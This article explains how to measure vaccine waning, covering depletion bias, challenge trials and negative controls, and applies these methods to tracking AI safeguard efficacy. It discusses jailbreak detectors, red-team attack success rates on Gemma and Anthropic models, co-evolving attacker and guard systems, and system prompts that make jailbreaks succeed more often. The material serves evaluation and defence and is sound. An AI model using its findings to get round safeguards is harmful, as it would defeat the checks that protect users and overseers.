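In the first period the vaccine group's risk was about 5% of the placebo group's, and in the last it was about 16%. The vaccine may have been wearing off, but a vaccine whose effect never changes can produce the same pattern.

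### How an unchanging vaccine can appear to wane

Suppose each group in a trial has 500 people at high risk and 500 at low risk. Without the vaccine, the chance of falling ill in any interval is 80% for a high-risk person and 10% for a low-risk person. The vaccine halves everyone's risk in every interval.

In the first interval, 400 high-risk and 50 low-risk people fall ill in the placebo group, compared with 200 and 25 in the vaccine group. Efficacy is $1 - 225/450$, or 50%. That leaves 550 people still well in the placebo group, 100 of them at high risk, and 775 in the vaccine group, 300 of them at high risk. In the second interval, 125 of the 550 in the placebo group fall ill (22.7%), as do about 144 of the 775 in the vaccine group (18.5%). Efficacy among people who were still well is therefore about 18%. A third interval would give −13%, as though the vaccine now increased the risk of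 disease.

Epidemiologists call this depletion of susceptibles. Gomes and colleagues used it to explain lower efficacy where disease was more common. In this trial, it means the later comparison is between a fairly high-risk vaccine group and a low-risk placebo group.

In *Debiasing hazard-based, time-varying vaccine effects using vaccine-irrelevant infections*, Ashby, Follmann and colleagues (2025) note that several observational studies in the winter of 2021 reported low or even negative effectiveness for COVID-19 vaccines, and that researchers suspect hidden bias. One possible source is depletion, and another is that people in those studies chose whether to be vaccinated.

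The bias can go the other way if protection is all-or-none. Suppose the vaccine instead makes half the high-risk people and half the low-risk people completely immune, and does nothing for the rest. The first interval looks exactly the same, but the second doesn't:

| | Placebo | Vaccine that halves every risk | Vaccine that fully protects half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases in first interval | 450 | 225 | 225 |
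| Still well | 550 | 775 | 775 |
| Cases in second interval | 125 | 144 | 63 |
| Efficacy in first interval | | 50% | 50% |
| Efficacy in second interval | | 18% | 65% |

Efficacy rises to 65% because the 500 immune people all stay in the vaccine group while it shrinks from 1,000 to 775, which raises their share of the group. This can hide real waning. If about 57 of the 500 lost their immunity between the intervals, efficacy would be 50% both times, and protection would appear stable.

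So an investigator who sees efficacy fall can't correct the estimate without knowing how the vaccine works. The correction needed also depends on how common the disease is. If the risks in the first example were a hundredth as large (0.8% and 0.1%), hardly anyone would leave either group, and efficacy in the second interval would be 49.9%.

### The challenge effect

Janvin and Stensrud deal with the problem by defining waning in terms of a hypothetical challenge trial that would avoid it. In a challenge trial, investigators deliberately expose people to an infection, for instance by dripping a measured dose of virus into the nose. This trial has four arms, two given the vaccine and two given a placebo. The investigators expose one vaccine arm and one placebo arm at the start of the first interval. They isolate the other two arms throughout the first interval, so nobody in them can catch the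 disease, and expose them at the start of the second.

Let $R_{v1}$ and $R_{p1}$ be the shares of the vaccine and placebo arms that fall ill after early exposure, and $R_{v2}$ and $R_{p2}$ the shares after late exposure. The challenge effects are

$$VE_1^{\text{challenge}} = 1 - \frac{R_{v1}}{R_{p1}} \qquad VE_2^{\text{challenge}} = 1 - \frac{R_{v2}}{R_{p2}}$$

The vaccine has waned if the challenge effect is smaller in the second interval than in the first. Isolation prevents depletion because everyone randomised to late exposure is still available to be exposed. In the example where the vaccine halves every risk, late exposure would make 450 of every 1,000 placebo recipients and 225 of every 1,000 vaccine recipients ill, so the challenge effect would be 50% in both intervals.

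Investigators rarely run trials like this because deliberately infecting people is often unethical, especially when they are the frail people whose protection matters most. Janvin and Stensrud therefore ask what investigators can learn about the challenge effect from an ordinary trial. Besides unchanged exposure and no interference, they assume that nobody falls ill without being exposed. They also assume that among people with the same measured characteristics, such as age, those who are exposed are no more or less susceptible than those who are not.

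The controlled exposure must also resemble participants' everyday exposures, which must stay similar from one interval to the next. A new variant could break this assumption, as could a change in mask wearing if it led people to inhale smaller doses of virus.

Exposure could mean living in a community where the disease is spreading, rather than being given the pathogen through the nose. Janvin and Stensrud describe a proposal to give people a flu vaccine in a randomly chosen week between August and November, then compare early and late recipients once flu arrives. Little flu circulates in those months, so participants have little exposure before the season starts, even without being isolated.

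### Bounds from an ordinary trial

Under these assumptions, the first challenge effect equals the ordinary efficacy in the first interval, before depletion begins. The second challenge effect is harder to estimate because an ordinary trial never shows what would have happened later to the people who fell ill early.

If the investigators had isolated those people during the first interval, perhaps all of them would have fallen ill in the second, or perhaps none. Janvin and Stensrud assume that the number of late cases under isolation lies between the number observed in the second interval and the total for both intervals. Let $V_1$ and $V_2$ be the shares of the original vaccine group that fell ill in each interval, and $P_1$ and $P_2$ the same for the placebo group. Then

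$$1 - \frac{V_1 + V_2}{P_2} \;\le\; VE_2^{\text{challenge}} \;\le\; 1 - \frac{V_2}{P_1 + P_2}$$

At the lower bound, every early case in the vaccine group would have become a late case, but none in the placebo group would have. The upper bound reverses this.

In the invented trial, where the vaccine halves every risk, the bounds are $1 - 369/125$, or −195%, and $1 - 144/575$, or 75%. They include the correct answer of 50%, but the range is too wide to be useful. When $V_1$ and $P_1$ are small compared with $V_2$ and $P_2$, both bounds move towards the ordinary efficacy for the second interval, because few people are missing from the comparison.

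For BNT162b2, Janvin and Stensrud used the first two periods in the earlier table, which lasted 71 and 61 days. The challenge effect was 95% in the first period and somewhere between 87% and 94% in the second. Depletion could explain the whole drop in ordinary efficacy, from 95% to 90%, only if isolating the placebo group during the first period would have at least doubled its cases in the second. Even if every first-period placebo case would have occurred in the second period instead, second-period efficacy would have reached only 94%.

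The estimates therefore suggest some waning, but the upper confidence limit for the 94% was 95%, the same as the estimate for the first period, so random error could account for that one-point difference. Janvin and Stensrud also calculated the ratio of the remaining risks, early over late, which should be below 1 if the vaccine has waned. It was between 0.36 and 0.81, but the confidence limit for the upper bound was 1.27. Extending the second period to day 190 brought that limit below 1. A longer period collects more cases, but it also gives the virus and people's behaviour more time to change, which makes the assumption of similar exposures less safe. A third analysis, which allowed for depletion between the two doses, gave wide bounds that were consistent with no waning.

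Undetected infections could also undermine the bounds. An early symptomless infection, which isolation would have prevented, may leave someone partly immune later. This is a realistic possibility, since the mRNA-1273 trial found more than twice as many symptomless infections in the placebo group as in the vaccine group. Janvin and Stensrud think their assumption may survive some natural immunity, since its upper limit already allows for every early case to become a late one.

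### A test that uses only counts

Investigators who don't need to know how far protection has fallen can test whether it has changed at all. The test compares the incidence ratios for the two intervals:

$$IR_1 = \frac{V_1}{P_1} \qquad IR_2 = \frac{V_2}{P_2}$$

These differ from hazard ratios because both intervals use everyone originally randomised as the denominator, not just the people still well.

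The null hypothesis is that a person who would fall ill if exposed to the virus in one interval would also fall ill if exposed in the other. Susceptible people exposed in the first interval therefore fall ill then, and the second interval's cases come only from susceptible people who were not exposed in the first. If the share of susceptible people not exposed is the same in both groups, it cancels and $IR_1$ equals $IR_2$.

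The vaccine that fully protects half its recipients passes this test. Its incidence ratios are $225/450$ and $62.5/125$, both 0.5, even though its ordinary efficacy appeared to rise from 50% to 65%.

An analyst can run the test on published results, without data on individuals. The estimate is $IR_1/IR_2$, and the variance of its logarithm is approximately the sum of the reciprocals of the four case counts. For BNT162b2, over the same two periods, the estimate is 0.48, with an interval from 0.279 to 0.825. The interval excludes 1, so the test rejects the null hypothesis, although the bounds were inconclusive on the same data.

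A trial of an oral vaccine against the stomach bacterium *Helicobacter pylori* among children in China gives a different result. In the first eight months there were 10 cases in the vaccine group and 36 in the placebo group, and between months 8 and 12 there were 4 and 14. Adjusted for time at risk, the incidence ratios are 0.280 and 0.287, so the estimate is 0.977. Antibody levels in the vaccine group did not fall significantly either. But with only four late cases among vaccinated children, the interval runs from 0.26 to 3.63, so the risk remaining after vaccination could have more than tripled without the test detecting it.

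The test is more powerful than the bounds because its null hypothesis is narrower. Under that hypothesis, a person who stays well after one exposure also stays well after the next, which fits all-or-none protection but not leaky protection. The vaccine that halves every risk has incidence ratios of 0.5 and $143.75/125$, or 1.15. The estimate is 0.43, with an interval of about 0.33 to 0.58, so the test would reject the null hypothesis even though the vaccine never waned.

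This is less of a worry for BNT162b2, because only a few per cent of the placebo group fell ill. The test could still give a misleading result for a leaky vaccine if nearly all the risk fell on a small group. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 people have a 40% risk per interval and the rest have none, and the vaccine always cuts the risk by 95%. Only 32 of 1,000 placebo recipients fall ill over the two intervals, but the incidence ratios are 0.05 and 0.08, which gives an estimate of 0.61. Such concentrated risk seems unlikely for COVID-19, since the United States had recorded about 22 million cases by 12 January 2021, roughly 7% of the population. Waning seems the more likely explanation for most of the change, and large studies of BNT162b2 in ordinary use also found waning in 2021.

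The test shows that protection changed, but the 0.48 doesn't measure how much was lost. If protection has changed, the second incidence ratio also depends on how many people the virus reached in each interval.

### Two histories behind the same data

Musta and Mooij argue that even perfect data from an ordinary trial can't show whether a treatment's effect wanes. In their hypothetical trial, 80% of the control group are still well after the first interval and 70% after the second, compared with 95% and 90% of the treated group. Ordinary efficacy falls from 75% in the first interval to 58% in the second.

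They then construct two populations that would both produce these figures. Each consists of two kinds of people, whom the investigators can't tell apart:

| Population | Share of people | Untreated risk, first then second interval | Efficacy, first then second interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 52% | 37.7%, 0.5% | 76%, 83% |
| A | 48% | 1.2%, 20.6% | 26%, 50% |
| B | 21% | 94%, 85% | 75%, 73% |
| B | 79% | 0.9%, 11% | 90%, 84% |

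The treatment becomes more effective for everybody in population A and wanes for everybody in population B. More participants wouldn't help distinguish the two, because the numbers who fall ill in each interval would be the same in both.

If everyone is always exposed, the challenge effect gives the wrong result for both populations, falling from 75% to 51% in A and rising from 75% to 77% in B. It averages the risks in each arm before taking their ratio, so it gives most weight to the people at high risk in that interval. In A, the treatment protects the high-risk people well in the first interval, but different people are at high risk in the second, and it protects them less well. The incidence ratios rise from 0.25 to 0.50 in both populations, so the count-based test would also indicate waning in both. Janvin and Stensrud's bounds for the second interval are 0% and 83%, which are too wide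 to show whether protection wanes.

Population A is contrived, since one group's risk almost disappears just as the other's jumps. Musta and Mooij acknowledge that this looks unrealistic, but suggest that a new variant could affect groups differently. If each person's untreated risk stayed constant, a fall in the challenge effect would mean that protection had waned for at least some people. The example is a good reason to state that assumption when measuring waning, but not to stop measuring it.

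A frailty model makes a different assumption. Frailty is a person's unmeasured level of risk, expressed as a number that multiplies their hazard. Suppose frailties follow a gamma distribution, a common choice for positive quantities, with mean 1 and variance $v$. If the vaccine always multiplies each person's hazard by $\theta$, the hazard ratio among people still well is

$$\theta \times \frac{1 + v\Lambda_0}{1 + v\theta\Lambda_0}$$

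where $\Lambda_0$ is the hazard that a placebo recipient of average frailty has accumulated so far. With $\theta = 0.5$ and $v = 1$, efficacy starts at 50%, drops to 33% when $\Lambda_0$ reaches 1, and to 20% when it reaches 3. An analyst who sees such a curve can fit the model and recover the constant 50%.

But a model in which frailty doesn't vary and the vaccine really wanes along the same curve fits equally well. Data on first infections can't distinguish the two, so the answer depends on which model the analyst chooses. Data from outside the comparison can help, such as trials of the same vaccine in places with more or less disease, as Gomes and colleagues proposed, or data on other infections in the same people.

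### When the placebo group gets the vaccine

Trials seldom keep a placebo group long enough to measure waning. In *Estimating Vaccine Efficacy Over Time After a Randomized Study is Unblinded*, Tsiatis and Davidian (2021) describe the trial of Moderna's vaccine, mRNA-1273, which opened on 27 July 2020. The FDA authorised the Pfizer vaccine for emergency use on 11 December and Moderna's a week later. From 24 December, participants attended clinic visits where they learned which injection they had received, and those on placebo could have the vaccine. Withholding it would have been hard to justify, but once the visits were over, no blinded placebo group remained for comparison.

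The switch allowed a new comparison between participants who had been vaccinated months apart but were now exposed to the same epidemic. Let $R(d)$ be the infection rate $d$ days after vaccination divided by the rate on placebo, so that efficacy is $1 - R(d)$. On any given date, the infection rates of people vaccinated $d_1$ and $d_2$ days ago have the ratio $R(d_1)/R(d_2)$, because the missing placebo rate cancels.

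This ratio shows whether protection wanes, but not how high it was to begin with. Tsiatis and Davidian get the starting level from the blinded part of the trial. Suppose efficacy there was 95% two months after vaccination, so that $R$ was 0.05. If people vaccinated eight months ago are later falling ill at twice the rate of people vaccinated two months ago, $R$ at eight months is 0.10 and efficacy is 90%. Their model does this for all the dates at once. In its simplest form, with $\ell$ as the six weeks mRNA-1273 takes to reach full effect,

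$$R(d) = \exp\{\theta_0 + \theta_1(d - \ell)\} \qquad d \ge \ell$$

A $\theta_1$ of zero means no waning, and a positive one means that efficacy falls.

People may take more risks once they know they are vaccinated. The method allows for this but assumes that unblinded, fully vaccinated people behave the same whichever group they started in. It also assumes that efficacy depends on time since vaccination and not on the date. A new variant would not violate this second assumption if it raised the risk by the same proportion with and without the vaccine, but a variant that escapes the vaccine would. Participants who asked to be unblinded early may have differed in risk from those who waited, so Tsiatis and Davidian weight the data to compensate.

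Follmann and colleagues proposed a blinded crossover for the COVID-19 trials. At a set time, the placebo group receives the vaccine and the vaccine group receives a placebo. Everyone ends up vaccinated, but nobody knows who had the vaccine first, so the groups are less likely to behave differently.

Crossover alone doesn't remove depletion. Suppose the investigators in the invented trial give the vaccine that halves every risk to the 550 placebo recipients still well after the first interval. Only 100 of them are at high risk, so 11.4% fall ill in the second interval, compared with 18.5% of the 775 people vaccinated at the start. The earlier recipients fall ill at 1.6 times the rate of the new ones, which looks like waning. The problem is small if few people fall ill before the crossover.

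### Using infections the vaccine doesn't target

Ashby and colleagues use other infections to measure the difference in risk that depletion leaves between vaccinated and unvaccinated people. A COVID-19 vaccine shouldn't prevent common colds, so if vaccinated people catch more colds than unvaccinated people, they are probably more exposed or more susceptible to respiratory infections in general. Statisticians call an outcome that the vaccine shouldn't affect a negative control.

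The correction divides one hazard ratio by another:

$$1 - VE(d) = \frac{\text{hazard ratio for the targeted disease}}{\text{hazard ratio for other infections}}$$

Suppose the high-risk people in the invented trial are also eight times as likely as the low-risk people to catch a cold. In the second interval, the vaccine group's risk of the targeted disease is 0.82 times the placebo group's. But because more high-risk people remain in the vaccine group, its risk of a cold is 1.63 times the placebo group's. Dividing 0.82 by 1.63 gives 0.50, so the corrected efficacy is 50%, which matches the vaccine's true efficacy.

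Ashby and colleagues derive this from a frailty model in which both kinds of infection share a frailty that can change over time. The frailty cancels in the division, so they don't have to choose a distribution for it. They fit a logistic regression to people who had either kind of infection, and estimate how the odds that it was COVID-19 depend on time since vaccination.

They applied the method to the booster phase of the mRNA-1273 trial, which ran from September 2021 to April 2022. This phase included 20,404 people who had already had two doses and could choose whether and when to have a third. Participants with respiratory symptoms were tested for COVID-19 and for 20 other pathogens. In the earlier blinded phase, the vaccine had almost no effect on illnesses caused by the other pathogens, but people who caught one of them had about three times the odds of also getting COVID-19. Both findings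 support using these illnesses as negative controls.

| Period and time since booster | Cox model | Corrected estimate | 95% interval for corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delta, 14 days | 87.5% | 91.8% | 83.7% to 95.9% |
| Delta, 60 days | 81.0% | 72.6% | −11.1% to 93.2% |
| Omicron, 14 days | 58.9% | 80.1% | 57.4% to 90.7% |
| Omicron, 4 months | 14.0% | 60.9% | 22.8% to 80.2% |

While Omicron was spreading, the booster's benefit seemed to nearly disappear within four months when estimated with the ordinary method, but most of it remained after the correction. Ashby and colleagues suspect the correction was larger for Omicron because more people were being infected, which speeds up depletion. For Delta, the correction made waning look steeper, but the interval at 60 days is too wide to conclude much from this.

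The people in these results chose whether to get a booster, so the correction removes the effects of both depletion and differences between those who got one and those who didn't. The table doesn't show how much each contributed. The division also works only if whatever raises the risk of COVID-19 raises the risk of the other infections in the same proportion. For example, people who got a booster may also have had a flu vaccine, which would reduce their other infections for a reason unrelated to COVID-19 risk and make the corrected efficacy too low.

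Ashby and colleagues also adjusted the curves so that efficacy could fall or stay level after a booster but never rise, which is biologically reasonable but limits the shapes the curves could take. All the estimates compare three doses with two, so the 60.9% is the further reduction in risk from the third dose four months after it was given. Protection compared with no vaccination could have been higher.

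## Tracking a safeguard's efficacy over time

Vaccine waning is hard to measure in large part because people change between measurements. A saved copy of a model keeps the same weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so its safeguard can't lose protection by ageing. Efficacy can still fall after release because attackers find new jailbreaks, the developer updates the model or the safeguard, or people use the model in new settings. Sometimes measured efficacy falls only because the method of measurement has changed.

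### What can change after release

New attacks can make an unchanged filter less effective. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) assembled 3,900 jailbreak prompts and 19,650 harmless ones dated between February and December 2023. They trained a detector on the first month's prompts and did not update it. It missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. If all those jailbreaks would have worked without the detector, its efficacy fell from 99.8% to 94.5%, and the share of jailbreaks that got through rose about 27-fold.

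Retraining the detector every week on its own verdicts largely prevented this. At a stricter setting, which wrongly flagged only 0.1% of harmless prompts, retraining cut the share of jailbreaks the detector missed from 4% to 0.3%. But Piet and colleagues assume that attackers don't know about the detector, and efficacy could decline faster against attackers who are trying to beat the filter.

A product can also change while keeping its name. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and suspended it three days later, when the US government imposed export controls. The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had got past the model's cybersecurity safeguards. The model returned on 1 July with a new classifier. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), this classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests.

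Another new classifier followed on 7 August. When a classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, a less capable model answers instead. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the update reduced these fallbacks by about 85% for biology. The fallback model had also changed, from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5. Tests of "Fable 5" in early June, July and late August would therefore have covered three different systems.

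A change in how attack success is measured can look like a change in protection. Mitra (2026), in *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations*, tested four generations of Google's Gemma models. The first version of the paper counted every response that wasn't a refusal as a successful attack, while the November revision counts only harmful responses. For Gemma 4, the first rule gives an attack success rate of 33.9% and the second gives 12.3%. Anyone who mistook these for the rates before and after a safeguard was added would calculate an efficacy of 64%, even though no safeguard had been added.

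Benchmarks change between editions too. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) reports that jailbreaks raised the rate of unsafe responses by 7.57 percentage points on average, compared with 19.8 points in the previous edition. It warns that the drop is not direct evidence that models have become safer, because the models, prompts, attacks and evaluators all changed.

If the ASR of a supposedly frozen model rises under the same attacks by more than chance would explain, the developer should check whether the system or the measurement has changed.

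### Retesting from a clean state

Challenge trials are rarely possible with people, but a developer can run the equivalent on saved copies of a model. Attacking one copy in January doesn't change the copy the red team attacks in July, so no request counts as already jailbroken when the second test starts.

To track efficacy over time, the developer has to save the weights and keep the filter, the system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message), the sampling settings and the judge the same. An automated attacker that learns from experience also has to start each test with its memory cleared. Qi, Wu and colleagues (2026) built such an attacker in *DARWIN* and reset its memory of what had worked whenever they changed the target or the set of requests.

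Depletion recurs if the developer uses results from the first test to choose requests for the retest. Suppose a safeguard completely blocks 180 of 200 requests and does nothing for the other 20, and attacks have a 60% chance of succeeding on any request it doesn't block. The red team breaks about 12 requests in the guarded arm and 120 in the unguarded arm, so efficacy is 90%. If the developer drops the 12 requests broken in the guarded arm from both arms before the retest, only 8 of the remaining 188 requests are unprotected. The red team will break about 5 of them, and efficacy will seem to have risen to 96%.

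Removing a request only from the arm where it was broken can cause the opposite error, as in the invented vaccine trial where efficacy stayed at 50% but appeared to fall to 18%. The same thing happens if a red team stops working on each request after its first success and then, months later, resumes with only the requests it hadn't broken. Stopping at the first success does no harm within one test, but the next test should start with the full list and a new attempt budget.

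Patching can also make efficacy misleading. If the developer patches every jailbreak found in the first test and then replays the same prompts, efficacy will be close to 100% even if the safeguard is no better at stopping anything else. Anthropic's figure of over 99% has this limitation because it measures the repair of one reported technique. To test whether a patch generalises, the red team should withhold some successful attacks from the people who write the patches.

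### A grid of safeguards and attacks

A developer who tests January's safeguard with January's attacks, and July's safeguard with July's attacks, has changed two things at once. Chouldechova and colleagues treat an ASR as an estimate whose meaning depends partly on the distribution of attacks, so the two tests estimate different quantities. The developer can fix this by saving each version of the safeguard and each set of attacks, then running every set against every version. Each of these tests also needs its own unguarded arm, with the same attacks and judge.

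The table gives three invented histories, with efficacy in brackets. In each one the developer measures 95% in January and 80% in July.

| History | Safeguard | ASR with January attacks | ASR with July attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | None | 60% | 70% |
| Stronger attacks | January version | 3% (95%) | 14% (80%) |
| | July version | 3% (95%) | 14% (80%) |
| Weaker safeguard | January version | 3% (95%) | 3.5% (95%) |
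| | July version | 12% (80%) | 14% (80%) |
| Both improved | January version | 3% (95%) | 21% (70%) |
| | July version | 0.6% (99%) | 14% (80%) |

Reading across a row shows the effect of the new attacks, and reading down a column shows the effect of the update. If the safeguard has become weaker, the developer can go back to the January version and regain 95%. If only the attacks have become stronger, going back does not help. If both have improved, going back would lower efficacy from 80% to 70%. In that last case, a developer who kept replaying the January attacks would see efficacy rise to 99% and miss the fall to 80% against the new attacks.

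The unguarded arm is needed because new attacks may be better in general. In the weaker-safeguard history, the January version's ASR rises from 3% to 3.5% under the July attacks. But the ASR without a safeguard rises in the same proportion, so the January version protects as well as before.

Small grids can detect only large changes. With 200 requests per arm, a fall in efficacy from 95% to 80% multiplies the remaining risk by 4, with a 95% interval of about 1.7 to 9.6 if the arms are independent. A fall from 95% to 90% doubles the remaining risk, but the interval is about 0.8 to 5.2, so chance could explain it.

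*DARWIN* contains a real grid like this, though without unguarded arms. Qi and colleagues let their attacker and a filter (the "guard") improve in response to each other. They saved both at seven stages as the attacker's collection of strategies grew from 50 to 200, then ran every saved attacker against every saved guard, with up to 60 tries per request. The attacker from the 150-strategy stage succeeded on 84% of requests against the guard from the 50-strategy stage. Later guards resisted earlier attackers better.

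This test counted an attack as successful if the guard let through a prompt that kept its harmful purpose, whether or not any model would have answered it. Without a guard, nearly every request would count as a success, so the 84% success rate corresponds to an efficacy of about 16% at stopping prompts. Efficacy against harmful answers could be higher, because the model behind the guard might refuse.

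The stages are also steps in a training process rather than dates, and each guard had trained on attacks from its own opponent. Qi and colleagues found better evidence of general improvement by testing guards on a fixed set of attacks of kinds they had kept out of training. These attacks succeeded 54% of the time against the earliest guard and 26% against the latest, a reduction of 52%. The final rate was 49% against a guard trained against an attacker that never got beyond its first 50 strategies.

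A safeguard's measured efficacy also depends on which model version the attacks were developed against. Mitra used an automated search to develop attacks against each of four Gemma generations, then replayed them on the other three. The attacks succeeded 12.3% to 33.7% of the time on the generation they were developed against, but only 1.4% to 7.9% of the time on the others. Attacks developed against Gemma 3 succeeded 33.7% of the time on Gemma 3 and 2.4% on Gemma 4, which makes Gemma 4 look 93% better. Attacks developed against Gemma 4 succeeded 12.3% of the time on Gemma 4 and between 4.5% and 6.7% on Gemma 3, which makes Gemma 4 look two to three times worse.

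Neither replay compares the two generations fairly. Plain harmful requests, which nobody had tuned to either one, had ASRs of 11.3% on Gemma 3 and 4.6% on Gemma 4, a 59% reduction. A safeguard grid should therefore include attacks developed against each version and some developed against neither.

### Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1

Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, followed three Anthropic models across two rounds of testing, some months apart. All three faced the same 7,826 harmful requests and two kinds of automated attack. One kind searches for a working prompt using the model's replies, and the other makes a single attempt at persuasion. An attack counted as successful only if at least four of five judge models agreed that the response was harmful. The last two columns apply the efficacy formula with an earlier model in place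 of the unguarded arm:

| Model | Successes in 15,652 attempts | ASR | Reduction against Opus 4.8 | Reduction against Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 902 | 5.76% | | |
| Fable 5 | 426 | 2.72% | 53% | |
| Fable 5.1 | 1,282 | 8.19% | −42% | −201% |

Attacks succeeded about half as often on Fable 5 as on Opus 4.8, and three times as often on Fable 5.1 as on Fable 5. These ratios compare one guarded system with another, so they don't measure safeguard efficacy. If attacks would succeed 30% of the time on Fable 5 without its safeguards and 90% of the time on Fable 5.1 without its safeguards, both sets of safeguards would have an efficacy of 91%, and the tripling would come entirely from the underlying models.

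Some evidence suggests that the underlying model did change. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 also covers Mythos 5.1, which has the same weights but more permissive safeguards. In single-turn tests, Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models did.

The attacker changed as well, because Franco used a newer model to write the attacks on Fable 5.1. Franco argues that a stronger attacker should have raised the success rates of both kinds of attack by a similar factor, but persuasion rose from 0.42% to 7.63% while search rose only from 5.02% to 8.75%. Search attacks on child-safety requests became about half as successful. Franco therefore trusts the direction of the change but not its size. Nobody has run the missing comparison, which is to test Fable 5 with the newer attacker.

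Franco attributes part of the change to how often each model answers at all. Opus 4.8 responded to 91.0% of the attempts, Fable 5 to 56.1% and Fable 5.1 to 76.4%. Among the attempts that got a response, the ASRs were:

| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 10.1% | 9.7% | 12.1% |
| Persuasion | 3.1% | 0.7% | 9.5% |

The models are close on search, so Franco concludes that Fable 5's advantage there came largely from declining to answer. Franco takes the remaining gap on persuasion as a real loss of robustness.

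This helps explain the result, but it isn't a reason to replace the original ASRs, because declining to answer a harmful request is one way a safeguard protects people. Counting only answered attempts may also mean comparing different sets of requests, since Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 may not have answered the same ones.

The comparison between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5.1 also depends on the judging rule. If one judge in five is enough to count a success, Fable 5.1 has a slightly lower ASR than Opus 4.8, at 9.91% against 10.39%. If all five must agree, Fable 5.1's ASR is three times that of Opus 4.8, at 4.11% against 1.37%. Fable 5 has the lowest ASR under every rule.

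Anthropic already has something close to the missing control arm in Mythos 5.1, which lacks Fable 5.1's extra safeguards but is still trained to refuse harmful requests and is available only to vetted users. Running the same attacks on both models would show how much the extra safeguards reduce the ASR. Repeating the comparison would fill in one cell of the grid with each release.

Official testers have not published a retest of one unchanged safeguard at several dates, though two comparisons come close. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested Fable 5's safeguards from before and after the July update. Anthropic reports that the center found both extraordinarily strong, but gives no success rates. AISI compared jailbreak times for two different systems.

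### Attacks outside the safeguard's scope

Outside researchers can rarely test a commercial model without its safeguards. They might instead use a negative control, which in vaccine studies is an outcome the vaccine should not affect, such as colds for a COVID-19 vaccine. For a filter that screens only biology requests, jailbreaks aimed at copyright infringement could serve as the control. This is a proposal, not an established method.

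Suppose the guarded ASR for biology requests rises from 3% to 12% between two dates, while the ASR for copyright requests rises from 20% to 40%. The biology filter can't have caused the copyright rise, so the attackers, the underlying model or the judge must have changed. Dividing the fourfold biology rise by the twofold copyright rise leaves a factor of 2, which may be due to the filter or to attacks aimed specifically at it.

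Franco's counts allow a rough test of this method. Fable's extra safeguards mainly cover cybersecurity and biology. Between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, successful attacks rose from 4 to 17 on cybersecurity requests (a factor of 4.25) and from 422 to 1,265 on all other requests (a factor of 3.0). The ratio of the two factors is 1.4, with an interval of about 0.5 to 4.2, so these counts are not good evidence that the cybersecurity safeguards weakened more than the other defenses.

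The division assumes that the other changes affected both kinds of request in the same proportion. That is doubtful here, because Fable 5.1 became much easier to persuade on some subjects than on others. The method also needs a safeguard with a narrow scope. Refusal training covers nearly every harmful subject, so few requests are left to use as a control.

Out-of-scope attacks are a useful check even when there is an unguarded arm. A biology filter should have zero efficacy against copyright jailbreaks on every date. If its measured efficacy is 30%, the two arms differ in something besides the filter, such as the system prompt.

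### The settings in which people use the model

Businesses and users often write their own system prompts to give the model a role or tone. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* tests whether these prompts affect jailbreaks, using seven older open-weight models and three attacks. The researchers prepared each attack against the model in its default state, then sent the same text after adding one of five system prompts. Each prompt described a personality, such as conscientious or extraverted, and none mentioned safety.

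One attack on Llama-2-7B succeeded on 2% of 50 requests by default and on 58% when the system prompt described a conscientious character. Another attack's success rate on Llama-3.1-8B fell from 54% to 2% under one of the personalities. In 18 of the 21 combinations of model and attack, at least one personality made the attack more successful. But no personality was consistently safer or riskier across models and attacks, so a developer can't test just one as the worst case.

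Ordinary job descriptions had similar effects. On Llama-2-13B, an attack with a default ASR of 14% succeeded on 64% of requests when the system prompt made the model a philosophy tutor and on 4% when it made the model a performance engineer. A developer who tested the default in January and the tutor in July would see the ASR more than quadruple, even though the model and the attack had not changed.

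None of these tests compares a model with and without a safeguard, so they don't show how much efficacy varies with the setting. A system prompt that doubles the attack success rate both with and without the safeguard, for example, leaves efficacy unchanged. Newer models may also be less sensitive to the setting, although Anthropic reports that the safety instructions in its website's system prompt improved Mythos 5.1's handling of harmful requests. Tests through the website and through the developer interface could therefore give different results on the same day.

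A developer can deal with this by choosing a few system prompts that resemble real use and running both arms under each of them at every date. The results should include the efficacy for each prompt as well as the average, because two models can have similar ASRs by default but different ones under other prompts. Under one attack, Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B had default ASRs of 88% and 90%. Across the five personalities, Llama-3-8B's ASR ranged from 72% to 84%, while Llama-3.1-8B's ranged from 38% to 86%.
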